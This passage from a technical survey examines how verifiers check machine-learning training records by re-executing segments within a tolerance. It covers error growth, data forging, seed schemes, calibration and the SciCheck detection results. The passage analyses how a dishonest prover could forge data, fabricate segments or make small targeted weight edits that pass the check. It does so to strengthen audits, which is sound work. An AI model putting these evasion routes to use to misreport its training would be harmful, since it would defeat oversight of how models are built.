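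Sampling is much weaker against a single altered segment, because the verifier has to draw that segment to detect the change. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the chance of drawing it was between 1.5 and 12 percent.

Now suppose the verifier reruns every segment and all of them pass. Write wᵢ for the recorded start of segment i and Rᵢ for the result of training through it on the declared data. Then the verifier has established that

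wᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ(wᵢ) + eᵢ, with ‖eᵢ‖ ≤ δ

Ignoring the chip noise in the verifier's own rerun, a record that passes the check describes the declared training plus a change to the weights of length at most δ at the end of each segment. For an honest prover, these changes are rounding noise. The check limits the length of the changes but not their direction.

The total effect of many small errors depends on their directions. If training has 100 segments, and each moves the weights one unit at right angles to all the others, the net movement is √100 = 10 units. If each segment also has an error of 0.1 units in a random direction, the errors add up to about 0.1 × √100 = 1 unit, a tenth of the net movement. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, as much as the net movement from training.

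More generally, for N such segments with relative error t, the total error is about t times the net movement if the errors point in random directions, and t√N times if they align. With 10,000 segments, aligned errors of 1 percent would be as large as the whole net movement. A tolerance that looks strict for one segment can therefore be loose for a whole run. This is a rather bad case because it assumes the segments move the weights at right angles to each other. If 100 segments all moved the weights in the same direction, they would cover 100 units, and aligned errors of 10 percent per segment would total 10 units.

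Errors from honest noise are unlikely to keep pointing in one direction, although a consistent difference between two types of chip might bias them. A verifier who keeps the error vectors, and not just their lengths, can check whether they align by adding them up. In the example, a sum of length near 10 instead of 1 would need an explanation. The test covers only the segments that the verifier has rerun.

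All this adds up the nudges as if they had no effect on later gradients, which they do. A simple case with one weight shows what can happen. If the loss is ½cw², the gradient is cw, and one training step turns a gap Δ between two copies into

(1 − ηc)Δ

At a learning rate η of 0.01, the gap shrinks to 37 percent of its original size in 100 steps if c = 1, where the loss is bowl-shaped. If c = −1, the loss curves downwards and the gap grows to 2.7 times its original size over the same 100 steps.

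Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove a general version of the first case for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped in every direction, and steps that are not too large. Replacing one training example with another whose gradient is nearly the same at the start of training changes the final weights by less than the original difference in gradients, provided a further condition holds on later uses of that example. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Dixit and colleagues warn that a small change in the data can then send training to a different minimum. Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found in experiments that small errors grew during training into clearly observable differences between the final models. So the simple sum can badly understate the effect of early nudges. It is probably a better guide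 late in training, when Kwok and colleagues found networks less sensitive to small changes.

### Could other data lead to the same weights?

Choi and colleagues divide soundness into two requirements. Faithfulness means that the recorded checkpoints could have come from the declared data. Uniqueness means that the prover can't find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights. Re-execution tests faithfulness but not uniqueness, because the rerun would still pass if training on a second dataset led to within δ of every checkpoint.

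This question matters in practice for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their data. Retraining without the data is the sure way to do this, but it is expensive. A company could instead keep the old model and present a training record in which other data replaces the deleted examples.

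*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Thudi, Jia and colleagues, proves that this is possible in principle for any tolerance above zero. As the batch size grows, the probability that other data from the same source can reproduce a training step within the tolerance approaches 1. The reason is that a step uses only the average gradient of its batch, and averages over large samples are all alike. If a single example's gradient typically lies a distance σ from the overall mean, the averages of two separate batches of b examples typically differ by about

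σ√(2/b)

This goes to zero as b grows, but slowly. Making the difference 10,000 times smaller through batch size alone would require batches 100 million times larger. The theorem assumes the forger can choose the batch size and draw unlimited data, but a real forger can do neither.

Baluta and colleagues asked the same question at zero tolerance, where the other data has to give exactly the same weights. They found conditions under which no other data can do this at a given step. A verifier can check these conditions quickly on a checkpoint, and every checkpoint they sampled met them, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The researchers trace the disagreement to details that the definitions leave unspecified, such as the size of the permitted error. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes between artists and machine learning companies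 over whether a model was trained on copyrighted work.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) object that the proof covers only substitutions of the kind tried in earlier work, which took replacements from the existing training set, and that a verifier often can't insist on zero tolerance. Baluta and colleagues argue that computation with the same seeds, software and hardware is deterministic, so any error indicates cheating. Suliman and colleagues agree that this works when the original hardware is available, and think it may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models. Without that hardware, zero tolerance would reject honest provers. In one of their examples, a verifier sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ on its own chip and sets the tolerance there, but honest training on another type of chip can differ by up to 10⁻⁶.

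To address the first objection, they consider arbitrary replacement data for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. They prove that, for a batch of one example, two different examples can't have the same gradient. In the first layer, the gradient for the weight from input i to unit j is xᵢεⱼ, where εⱼ is the error signal at that unit, and the gradient for the unit's constant term is εⱼ. Dividing the first by the second gives xᵢ, as long as εⱼ isn't zero, so the gradient determines the whole example.

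Averaging over a batch removes this protection. With b examples of d numbers each, a forger has db numbers to adjust. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many other batches have exactly the same gradient if

db > d₁(d + b)

where d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For pictures of 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, this holds for batches of 115 or more. Such a batch would pass at any realistic tolerance, since only rounding would separate the two results.

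But these solutions can contain any real numbers, while genuine pictures have whole pixel values from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a solution that is also a valid picture, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that none exists. A verifier should therefore inspect the data as well as rerun the training, because invalid pixel values reveal the substitution even when w' matches.

The substitutions in earlier work used valid data and matched only approximately. Suliman and colleagues measured them and found that replacing every example in a batch produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, or at least 100 times in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format. When they replaced only one example in a large batch, the error was sometimes close to the honest one and sometimes nearly 100,000 times as large. It was small when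 the model already handled the replaced example well, because such an example contributes little to the gradient. The evidence for uniqueness is therefore much stronger for whole batches than for single examples.

Dixit and colleagues approach uniqueness by measuring how much room there is for substitutes. For a given example, they consider the set of all data points whose gradient matches its gradient within ε. They prove that, for small ε and under mild conditions on the loss, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

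ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r is a number below d that depends on the model's gradients. With d = 100 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times smaller cuts the bound by a factor of 10⁴⁹. Dixit and colleagues extend the result to batches. This does not contradict the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, which fixes the tolerance and lets the batch grow, because Dixit and colleagues fix the batch size and shrink the tolerance.

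Small volume again means only that ordinary data almost never produces a substitute by luck, but a forger who searches for one isn't relying on luck. Dixit and colleagues answer that a forger would have to use highly unusual data, which statistical tests on the declared batches could detect. That is reasonable for a batch full of engineered examples, but a single one in a web-sized dataset would be hard to distinguish from the odd examples that web data normally contains.

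### A seed derived from the dataset

Choi and colleagues defend uniqueness with their dataset-derived seed, which fixes the initial weights and the data order. Its formula is

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is the prover's 32-bit number, which lets it run the same experiment more than once.

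This makes the forger's problem circular. To design data that pushes the weights in a useful direction, the forger has to know the weights at that point in training. Those depend on the initial weights and the data order, which depend on the seed s, which depends on the data. Changing the data changes the seed, so the forger has to start again. Checking the initial weights and data order against s involves no training, so the tolerance δ doesn't apply, and a dataset that differs by one example fails however large δ is.

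Choi and colleagues argue informally that a forger's second dataset, with its own seed, is very unlikely to lead to the same final weights, because training is equally likely to end at any reordering of a solution's hidden units. Suppose these reordered solutions all lie more than 2r apart, where r is now a distance. Then at most one of them can be within r of the forger's target, which is close enough to be useful. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,567 orderings, so trying all 4.3 billion values of the 32-bit number would then succeed with a probability below 1 in 10^2,500.

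The argument fails if the solutions aren't far apart. In a linear model, for instance, a second dataset with a valid seed can lead to nearly the same weights. In another counterexample, from Choi and colleagues, a two-layer network trained on labels that are all zero always ends with every weight at zero. They leave open which conditions would rule such cases out, but they note that for a particular model the verifier can reorder the final weights and measure the distances.

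The free 32-bit number also weakens the scheme a little, because it lets a forger choose among 4.3 billion combinations of starting weights and data order. The scheme has to be sound even for the combination that suits the forger best. If one in a billion allowed a forgery, about four would. The circularity also would not stop a forger who could design data that pushes almost any network in a chosen direction, whatever its current weights. Choi and colleagues knew of no way to do this.

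The scheme needs the data in advance, which excludes reinforcement learning and fully online training. It can handle data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each. Rerunning a segment checks that the prover followed the data order. For the many segments that nobody reruns, Choi and colleagues rely on signs that a model has briefly overfitted to the data it has just seen. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always overfit in this way.

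The largest gap is that the seed protects only against rewriting the record afterwards. A prover can declare a dataset, derive the seed from it correctly, and then mix in undeclared data during training. The initialization and data order will still be correct. Only re-execution can reveal the extra data, so detection again depends on δ.

### How much tolerance four claims can bear

A tolerance can be harmless when checking one claim but make a match worthless as evidence for another. The figures below are rough estimates for a prover who skips work or swaps data. They don't hold if someone designed the record to match within the tolerance.

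| Claim | Smallest falsehood that matters | Tolerance it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | An independently trained model in its place | Any distance well below the reference distance |
| Computing power spent | Half the training missing | Relative error of about 0.5 |
| Bulk of the data | One example in a hundred replaced | Relative error of about 0.14 |
| Absence of small tampering | One planted example, or a slight edit to the weights | Zero or close to it |

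Identity, the claim that the delivered model is the one in the training record, is the easiest to verify. If the delivered file is the last checkpoint in the record, their hashes match and the verifier needs no tolerance. The verifier needs a tolerance when it has only an approximate copy of that checkpoint, such as its own rerun of the last training segment. The argument that a match is unlikely to occur by chance applies fully here, because a separately trained model would have weights far from the copy's. But a lightly edited version of the model would also be close, so a match shows that the two models are closely related, not that they are identical.

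Claims about computing power can be checked with a loose tolerance because the rules are coarse. Shavit's design aims to catch violations of at least a factor of two, and he suggests that missing smaller ones may have limited consequences. A relative tolerance of 0.5 is enough to support a claim that a developer did at least a certain amount of training, since it hides at most half the steps.

A match isn't enough to prove the opposite claim, that the prover stayed below a limit. Re-execution shows that the recorded steps account for the recorded change in the weights. It can't show what the prover's other chips were doing, or whether the supposedly random starting weights came from earlier training. Deriving the seed from the dataset deals with the second problem, but the first requires some way of accounting for the chips.

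For the bulk of the data, the tolerance depends on how large a replaced share p the verifier wants to notice. Suppose the replacements come from the same source as the declared data, training uses plain gradient descent, and differences between examples dominate each batch's gradient. By the same reasoning as for two separate batches, the relative error is then about

√(2p)

Replacing 1 percent of the examples gives an error of 0.14, and replacing 10 percent gives 0.45. A tolerance of 0.84 would accept a run with about 35 percent of the examples replaced. When batches are so large that their averages barely vary, the error is smaller and the verifier needs a stricter tolerance. Data of a different kind, such as computer code among novels, should be easier to detect, because it pushes the weights in a consistent direction at every step and the error accumulates.

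The same estimate shows why single examples are hard to detect. Replacing one typical example in one batch of 2,000, in a segment of 50 steps, gives a relative error of about 0.004, and an example that the model already handles well would give less. A developer who wants to prove that it never used a particular copyrighted text or medical record is making a claim about a single example.

Small tampering can bear the least tolerance, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect if someone chooses its direction. Let f be one output of the network, such as its score for a particular answer to a particular input. For a small change Δ to the weights,

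change in f ≈ ∇f · Δ

where ∇f lists how strongly f responds to each weight. Among all changes of length δ, the one that points along ∇f has the largest effect, ‖∇f‖δ. A change of the same length in a random direction typically has an effect of about ‖∇f‖δ/√n, where n is the number of weights. For a million weights the ratio between the two is 1,000, and for a billion it is about 32,000. Rounding noise of length δ may therefore leave a model's behavior untouched while a deliberate edit of the same length changes a chosen answer. The verifier sees the same distance in both cases.

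A verifier could try to set δ below the size of the smallest harmful edit, but nobody has a general way to calculate that size. The verifier would also have to rerun every segment, because a prover can make the edit in just one. Re-execution can therefore rule out small tampering only if the verifier repeats all of training and reproduces the recorded weights exactly.

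## Measurements: how far honest reruns drift apart

A tolerance is usable only if honest provers can meet it. The difference between honest reruns depends on the model, chips, software and segment length. No theory predicts this difference well, so researchers measure it by repeating training runs and comparing the weights.

### The first measurements, on image classifiers

In 2021 Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers. One was ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in 10 classes. The other was the deeper ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each run made 200 passes through 50,000 pictures, with 390 steps per pass. They then retrained from the recorded weights with the same data order and settings, and divided the largest reproduction error by the reference distance. For ResNet-20 the results were:

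| Distance measure | Every step checked separately | Whole run repeated | Whole run, deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| l2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| l-infinity | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

An honest repeat of the whole run ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained network would.

The strength of the check depends on the error divided by the length of the training step, so the figure of 0.001 for single steps looks better than it is. It amounts to about 0.07 in l2 distance, and a single step moves the weights only a little.

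The last column shows results with library settings that replace some routines, such as convolution, with versions meant to give the same result every time. These settings reduced the l2 error for ResNet-20 by about 40 percent, but they slowed training a lot and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues suspect that most of the randomness in that network came from operations the settings did not cover. That was probably a limit of the software at the time, since in 2024 Srivastava and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 repeatedly on one type of chip and got identical weights each time.

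Checkpoint spacing also matters. With one checkpoint per pass, which many developers save anyway, the error stayed well below the reference distance. On CIFAR-10, it was smaller than the error that remained over a whole run with deterministic operations. Wider spacing reduces the prover's storage but increases the verifier's work, because the verifier in this scheme reruns at least one segment from every pass. That is at least 12 of every 390 steps, or about 3 percent of training, with 12-step segments, but all of training with one checkpoint per pass.

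Jia and colleagues also varied the learning rate, using 12-step segments. The error changed little until they set the rate to 1, where it rose sharply. They attribute this to training becoming so unstable at that rate that a tiny difference leads to different weights within a few steps. They again measured error against the reference distance, but a lower rate also shortens the segment displacement, so the error relative to that displacement could still rise. The results therefore don't show that low learning rates are harmless.

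### Why the error grows with segment length

Jia and colleagues model the chip noise as a random error at each step, drawn independently from the same distribution. They use this assumption to prove that the entropy of a training run grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy is a logarithmic measure of how many different paths the run could have taken, so the number of paths grows exponentially. Two long runs therefore can't be expected to follow the same path, but entropy doesn't measure how far apart they end up.

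If these errors had no effect on later gradients, their unrelated directions would make the total grow only with the square root of the number of steps k:

error after k steps ≈ √k × error after one step

Over ResNet-20's 78,000 steps, square-root growth would multiply a single-step error of 0.001 by about 279, to 0.28 of the reference distance. The measured value was 0.955. Rounding in the published single-step error can't explain the gap, because even 0.0015 would give only 0.42. The prediction should also be too high, if anything, since it uses the largest single-step error instead of a typical one. So training must have enlarged the differences.

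The same effect is much clearer in a language model. Chang and colleagues compared two runs of a billion-parameter model that started from identical weights on the same machine. After one step, the distance between their weights was 0.0000025 of the length of the weight vector. After 100 steps it was 0.019, about 7,600 times as much, where independent errors would have grown only tenfold. Some of this growth may come from the learning rate, which developers usually raise gradually at the start of training, so later steps add larger errors. But even if each step's error were proportional to the step number, 100 independent errors would add up to only about 580 times the first.

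Amplification doesn't have to be strong to have this effect. Suppose each step multiplies the existing gap by a factor a and adds a new independent error of length ν. After k steps the gap is about

ν × √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2k−2))

With a = 1, this reduces to the square-root rule. With a = 1.084, it gives a factor of about 7,600 after 100 steps, so growth of 8.4 percent per step would be enough. The constant rate is only an illustration, because Kwok and colleagues found that such gaps do not grow exponentially.

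The growth also has a limit. Two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length are √2, or 1.41, times that length apart. The finished language models that Chang and colleagues compared were 1.42 times the weight length apart when their seeds differed, so independently trained models are practically perpendicular. A same-seed repeat can't drift much further apart than that. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the repeat was already 86 percent as far from the original as a run with another seed. It reached 94 percent about halfway through training and was still at that level at the end.

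Short segments are necessary because amplification can make the error grow faster than the segment displacement. Without amplification, the error would grow as √k. The displacement would grow at least as fast unless the steps partly undid one another, so the relative error would stay level or fall as segments got longer, and a verifier would have no reason to prefer short ones.

### Reruns of language models

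The most detailed measurements on language models come from 2026 experiments by Chang and colleagues, who wanted to know how much of a model's behavior depends on its particular training run. They repeated the pretraining of another group's released models, using the same initial weights and data order. They also repeated post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The last column below gives the distance between the two runs as a share of the distance between runs with different seeds.

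| Training repeated | What differed between the two runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 150-million-parameter model, first 1,250 of 38,157 steps | Chip noise only | 79% |
| 150-million-parameter model, first 1,250 of 38,157 steps | Chip model and software as well | 82% |
| Billion-parameter model, whole run | Chip noise only | 93.5% |
| Billion-parameter model, whole run | Chip model and software as well | 94.4% |
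| Post-training of a billion-parameter model | Chip noise only | about 19% |
| Post-training of a billion-parameter model | How the chips divided the work | 26% |

The two post-training rows use a different baseline, because changing the post-training seed changes only the order of the examples, and both runs start from the same pretrained model. Even so, honest repeats of post-training stayed much closer together than honest repeats of pretraining. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are less sensitive to small changes.

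In the pretraining rows, moving to other chips and software barely increased the distance. That is weak evidence that hardware doesn't matter, because runs this close to the ceiling have little room to drift further. The first 100 steps are more informative, but for those Chang and colleagues only compared machines with the same model of chip. Two runs on different machines ended up 2 to 7 percent further apart than two runs on the same machine.

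The 94 percent figure also makes the repeat look more like an unrelated model than it is. The cosine between its weights and the original's was 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for runs with different seeds. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so 0.110 is a clear sign of common origin. But the similarity may come only from the shared initial weights, in which case it is not evidence about the training data.

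A retraining of Pythia-160M, a small public language model, gives similar evidence from behavior. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studies how a model can pick up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, an effect that is stronger between closely related models. The effect between the original and its rerun was only about as strong as between models that share initial weights but were trained on the data in different orders. According to the paper, the small differences caused by dividing batches differently can accumulate over pretraining. The paper also reports a systematic difference between two versions of the training software, one of which shrank some unused weights more than the other. A verifier using the wrong version could see such an error in every segment.

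The best evidence on how reruns differ between chip models comes from Srivastava and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2 for one pass through a set of Shakespeare texts. They used three NVIDIA chips (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti) with the same software version, seeds and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of chip matched exactly. Runs on different types moved steadily apart during training, but stayed much closer than runs with different data orders. Fixing the seeds was not enough for GPT-2, because a standard routine that switches off random units during training gave varying results for long inputs, so the researchers wrote their own.

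Language model pretraining runs can also agree exactly. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), the researchers inserted one extra training example into some runs and not others. To check that nothing else differed, they hashed the weights at step 199, just before the insertion, and runs with the same seed had identical hashes.

There is little evidence on low-precision formats. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of reproduction errors in 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit training of a large language model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how language models' word probabilities in a 16-bit format vary across four chips, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. But it covers only models in use, where errors don't feed back into the weights.

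There also appear to be no published measurements at frontier scale. A full repeat of the billion-parameter model took about 745 chip-hours, or four days on one eight-chip machine, and frontier models take vastly more compute to train. Their developers could repeat a short segment of training, and some may have done so privately. Extrapolating from the small models would be risky, because frontier training divides each sum among many more chips and often uses lower precision.

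### Setting δ from honest reruns

Jia and colleagues say that the verifier should calibrate δ before checking anything, since the right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the checkpoint spacing and the training settings. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the average length of a few gradient updates. They also mention that the law could prescribe a range. The rule of thumb is loose for one-step segments. If the true update is 20 percent longer than average, a prover who skips it fails, but one who takes only a fifth of the step passes.

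Choi and colleagues calibrated the tolerance on the segment being checked. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so each segment between checkpoints covered about 490 million tokens (words or parts of words). They reran the first, tenth and last segments several times on the reported data and used the distances between these honest reruns as a reference for the tolerance.

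SciCheck, the system by Nguyen and colleagues, calibrates once for each verifier. The verifier first trains a model of its own with the prover's settings. It then re-executes 50-step segments of that run, records the relative error e of each, and sets

δ = the larger of 10 × (largest e) and 0.0001

The floor of 0.0001 is there for verifiers whose reruns match exactly or almost exactly. Without it, their δ would be close to zero, and any small difference on the prover's side would count as cheating.

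For a small convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, δ ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the verifier, so the largest errors in honest reruns were between 0.005 and 0.084. That is a seventeenfold range for networks with at most 500,000 parameters. If a verifier's largest error had reached 0.1, δ would have been 1, and a prover who did no training could have passed.

Even with the tenfold margin, the check wrongly rejected 3 percent of honest runs of this network, so some honest segments had errors more than ten times the largest that the verifier had seen in its own. Nguyen and colleagues traced three of these rejections to networks with 300,000 parameters. They repeated that part of the experiment twice with new verifiers and the same seeds for the provers, and the check rejected no honest runs, so the original calibration was probably at fault. A rule based on the single largest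 error depends heavily on whether the calibration happened to include a segment with an unusually large error.

Chang and colleagues ran into the same problem three times, although they were only checking their own work:

- They decided in advance that their repeat of the 150-million-parameter model should stay within 1 percent of the original on a standard measure of prediction error. It was off by up to 4.7 percent. They then trained a second repeat and found that their own two runs differed from each other by at least as much.
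- To test whether two training jobs could share the same chips, they compared the losses over 50 steps with limits based on one pair of earlier runs. Four of the six runs fell outside the limits, including two with the same settings as the pair. They could not tell whether sharing had changed the training or the limits were too narrow.
- Before changing how the chips divided the work in post-training, they required the weights to stay within 1.25 times the distance between two identical runs. The test run just passed, at 1.249. When they later repeated the comparison on twelve models, only two were within that limit.

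In the third case, the ratio ranged from 1.16 to 1.61 and rose from the first pretrained model to the third. These models differed only in their pretraining seed, so a tolerance calibrated on one model may be too strict for another trained by the same recipe. A margin of 1.7 would have covered all twelve, but nobody could have known that from the first pair alone.

### False rejections over many segments

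A verifier who wants to catch at least 95 percent of records with a tenth of their segments missing has to check 29 segments. Suppose each honest segment has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that an honest run fails at least once is then

1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.25

so the verifier would wrongly accuse one honest developer in four.

The rejections in SciCheck were rarer than this. A rejection rate of 3 percent per run, with 10 segments checked, corresponds to about 0.3 percent per segment. At that rate, about 8.5 percent of honest runs would fail if 29 segments were checked.

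Both calculations assume that segments fail independently, which is doubtful. The verifier applies the same δ to every segment of a run, so if δ is too low, many segments may fail together, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs. With a failure rate of 1 percent per segment, the share of honest runs that fail at least one of 29 checks can be anywhere from 1 percent, if every run that fails one check fails them all, to 29 percent, if no run fails more than one.

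The verifier can lower the rate by calibrating on more honest segments. Suppose it reruns n of them and sets δ to the largest error, with no margin. If the prover's 29 segments are honest and as noisy as the verifier's, any of the n + 29 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The prover fails if the largest is among its own 29, which has a probability of

29 / (n + 29)

With 99 calibration segments, this is 23 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent, the verifier needs 2,871 segments, or about 144,000 training steps at 50 steps each, which is nearly twice as many as in the whole ResNet-20 run. A multiplier like the one in SciCheck avoids the need for these extra segments, but it also gives a dishonest prover more room to deviate from honest training.

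Honest work is also more likely to be rejected when one model builds on another. Each model needs its own proof, and Jia and colleagues point out that the whole chain's chance of passing is the product of the individual chances. If each honest proof passes 75 percent of the time, a chain of three passes only 42 percent of the time.

Retrying failed segments helps, but less than it would if repeated failures were independent. The recorded weights w' contain the prover's noise, which stays the same however often the verifier reruns the segment, so an honest prover whose chips produced an unusually large error there is likely to fail again. If the failures came only from noise in the verifier's rerun, a segment would fail twice in a row with a probability of 0.01 percent, and only 0.3 percent of honest runs would fail any of the 29 checks twice.

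## Detection experiments: telling honest runs from false ones

Researchers rerun honest training to measure how often a check rejects honest provers. They also create false records and count how many the check accepts.

### SciCheck's 2,700 runs

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three small networks: a plain multilayer network that detects signals in particle-physics data, the convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs pictures of handwritten digits. Each came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. For every combination of network, size and random seed, one verifier checked 15 honest runs and 45 false ones, for a total of 1,620 runs. Another 1,080 runs served as controls, in which only the verifier's own training changed.

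In the false runs, the prover reversed the signs of part of each gradient, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped the end of training and fabricated the rest of the record. The affected part was 10, 30 or 50 percent of the gradient, the data or the training run.

SciCheck has two layers, and the prover must pass both. First, the verifier trains a reference model with the prover's settings on 30 percent of the prover's data to learn what gradient statistics an honest run produces, and compares them with the statistics the prover reports. Second, the verifier re-executes ten randomly chosen 50-step segments, using a tolerance δ calibrated on its own run.

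The main measure of success is the F1 score, which penalizes both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + R)

Here C is the number of false runs caught, M the number missed and R the number of honest runs rejected. A perfect check scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues computed the score on groups of 5 false and 15 honest runs, so a verifier who rejected every run would score 10/25, or 0.40.

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | False runs accepted |
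|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer | 0.966 | 0% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional | 0.906 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% | 3.7% |

The last column averages very different cases. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed signs or corrupted data, even at 10 percent. The only false runs it accepted were fabricated ones. It accepted none of these when the prover had skipped half of training, 2 to 4 percent when the prover had skipped 30 percent, and 31 to 47 percent, depending on the network, when the prover had skipped 10 percent.

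Reversed signs and corrupted data affect every segment, so it doesn't matter which ten the verifier draws. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the verifier would catch a prover who tampers with only a few segments.

Re-execution alone did as well as the full system on two of the networks and slightly better on the convolutional one (0.922), where the statistical layer mainly added false rejections.

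The statistical layer also takes the most time. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as one retraining, mostly because the reference run is itself a full-length training run. For the middle-sized multilayer network, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification 51.6, of which re-executing the ten segments took 0.38. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that verification is no faster than retraining, but reply that an independent retraining gives no verdict. Re-executing every segment of the prover's run, however, would give a verdict in about the time of one retraining and leave no fabricated segment unchecked. The verifier would still need some honest segments of its own to set δ, and the prover would have to keep every checkpoint (up to 3.8 gigabytes even for these networks).

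The reference run is easier to justify when many provers train with the same settings, because one verifier can use the same run for all of them. In the experiments, each verifier used its reference run for 60 submissions.

### Why statistics missed fabricated runs

At every step the prover reports 13 statistics, such as the loss and the spread of the gradient entries, plus one gradient norm per layer. The most useful of them is the effective signal, which measures how far the gradient entries agree in sign:

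effective signal = m² / (m² + v)

Here m is the mean of the gradient entries and v is their variance. The denominator equals the mean of the squared entries, so reversing signs doesn't change it. But if the prover reverses the sign of each entry with probability f, the mean shrinks to (1 − f)m − fm = (1 − 2f)m, and the effective signal is multiplied by (1 − 2f)². Reversing 10 percent of the signs leaves 64 percent of the signal, and reversing 30 percent leaves 16 percent.

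SciCheck rejects a run whose average signal is below 40 percent of the verifier's. This threshold should catch sign reversals above 14 to 18 percent, depending on the network. In the experiments, it caught every run with 30 or 50 percent reversal. At 10 percent reversal, it caught none of the runs on two of the networks and 29 percent of them on the convolutional one, so the verifier needed re-execution at that level.

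Fabricated runs don't change this statistic or any of the others, because the forger filled the gap with genuine statistics from earlier in the same run. A separate test for repeated stretches never flagged them, because the added noise hid the repetition. Although the detectors did little better than a coin flip on these runs, the main one ranked a run with corrupted data as more suspicious than an honest run 98 percent of the time for the multilayer network and almost always for the autoencoder.

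A verifier without access to checkpoints would have to rely on the statistics alone. Used this way and tuned for each network, the statistical layer reached F1 scores of 0.558, 0.433 and 0.609, not far above the 0.40 that rejecting every run would score. The tuning was meant to keep false rejections below 5 percent, but the average rates with new verifiers were 5.2, 6.7 and 9.6 percent, mostly because a few reference runs were unusual.

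The prover also supplies the statistics and could submit those of a different, honest run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest recomputing the statistics for every re-executed segment and comparing them with the reported ones, which would at least tie the two layers to the same computation.

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in an older scheme that judges a series of checkpoints by six statistical properties. They tested it on an honest record and a forged one, with checkpoints five passes through the data apart. Five of the properties had the same value in both records. The sixth, the largest distance between neighboring checkpoints, is supposed to be smaller in an honest record. It was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forged one, so it wrongly favored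 the forged record.

### How many segments to check

Only re-execution catches a fabricated run, so the outcome depends on which segments the verifier draws. Suppose a run has N segments, m of them are false, and the verifier draws k different ones at random. The chance that it misses all the false ones is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

The first factor is 1 − f, where f = m/N is the false share. Each later factor is smaller, because drawing a genuine segment raises the false share of those that remain. The product is therefore at most (1 − f)ᵏ, the bound that gave 29 draws for a 95 percent chance of catching a run with a tenth of its segments false. With SciCheck's ten draws, at most 35 percent of such runs would pass, 3 percent if three tenths of the segments are false, and 0.1 percent if half are.

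For short runs, the bound gives more draws than necessary. The convolutional network's training had only 83 segments, and nine were at least partly false when the prover skipped a tenth of the steps. In this case the exact formula gives 23 draws, while the bound gives 29. Both are a large share of such a short run. 29 segments are 35 percent of this run but would be 0.3 percent of a run with 10,000 segments.

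The measurements roughly agree with the bound. When a tenth of the training was skipped, 38 percent of the fabricated runs passed re-execution for the multilayer network and 31 percent for the autoencoder. For the convolutional network, 22 of 45 passed, or 49 percent, although the exact formula predicts 30 percent. Nguyen and colleagues traced these 22 runs and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten segments drawn was false. This was probably bad luck, although that many misses would happen in only about one experiment in a hundred if the draws were independent.

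The remaining run was the one with the partly trained segment. The verifier drew that segment but accepted it because its error of 0.58 was below the δ of 0.65. The δ was this loose because convolutions on the verifier's chip don't give the same result every time, which made the verifier's own reruns noisy.

The bound assumes that every false segment fails once the verifier draws it, but this one passed. For the bound to hold, m must count only the segments whose error would exceed δ. Here m drops from nine to eight, which raises the predicted pass rate from 30 to 34 percent. The correction is small because only one segment was partly false. If a prover did too little work in every segment but stayed below δ each time, m would be zero, and drawing more segments wouldn't make detection more likely.

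### Added and missing data in GPT-2

In 2023 Choi and colleagues tested their tools on a much larger network, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its 1,000-step segments were too long for a verifier to retrain many, so they wanted to check every segment with a test that needed little compute, and retrain only the few that looked suspicious.

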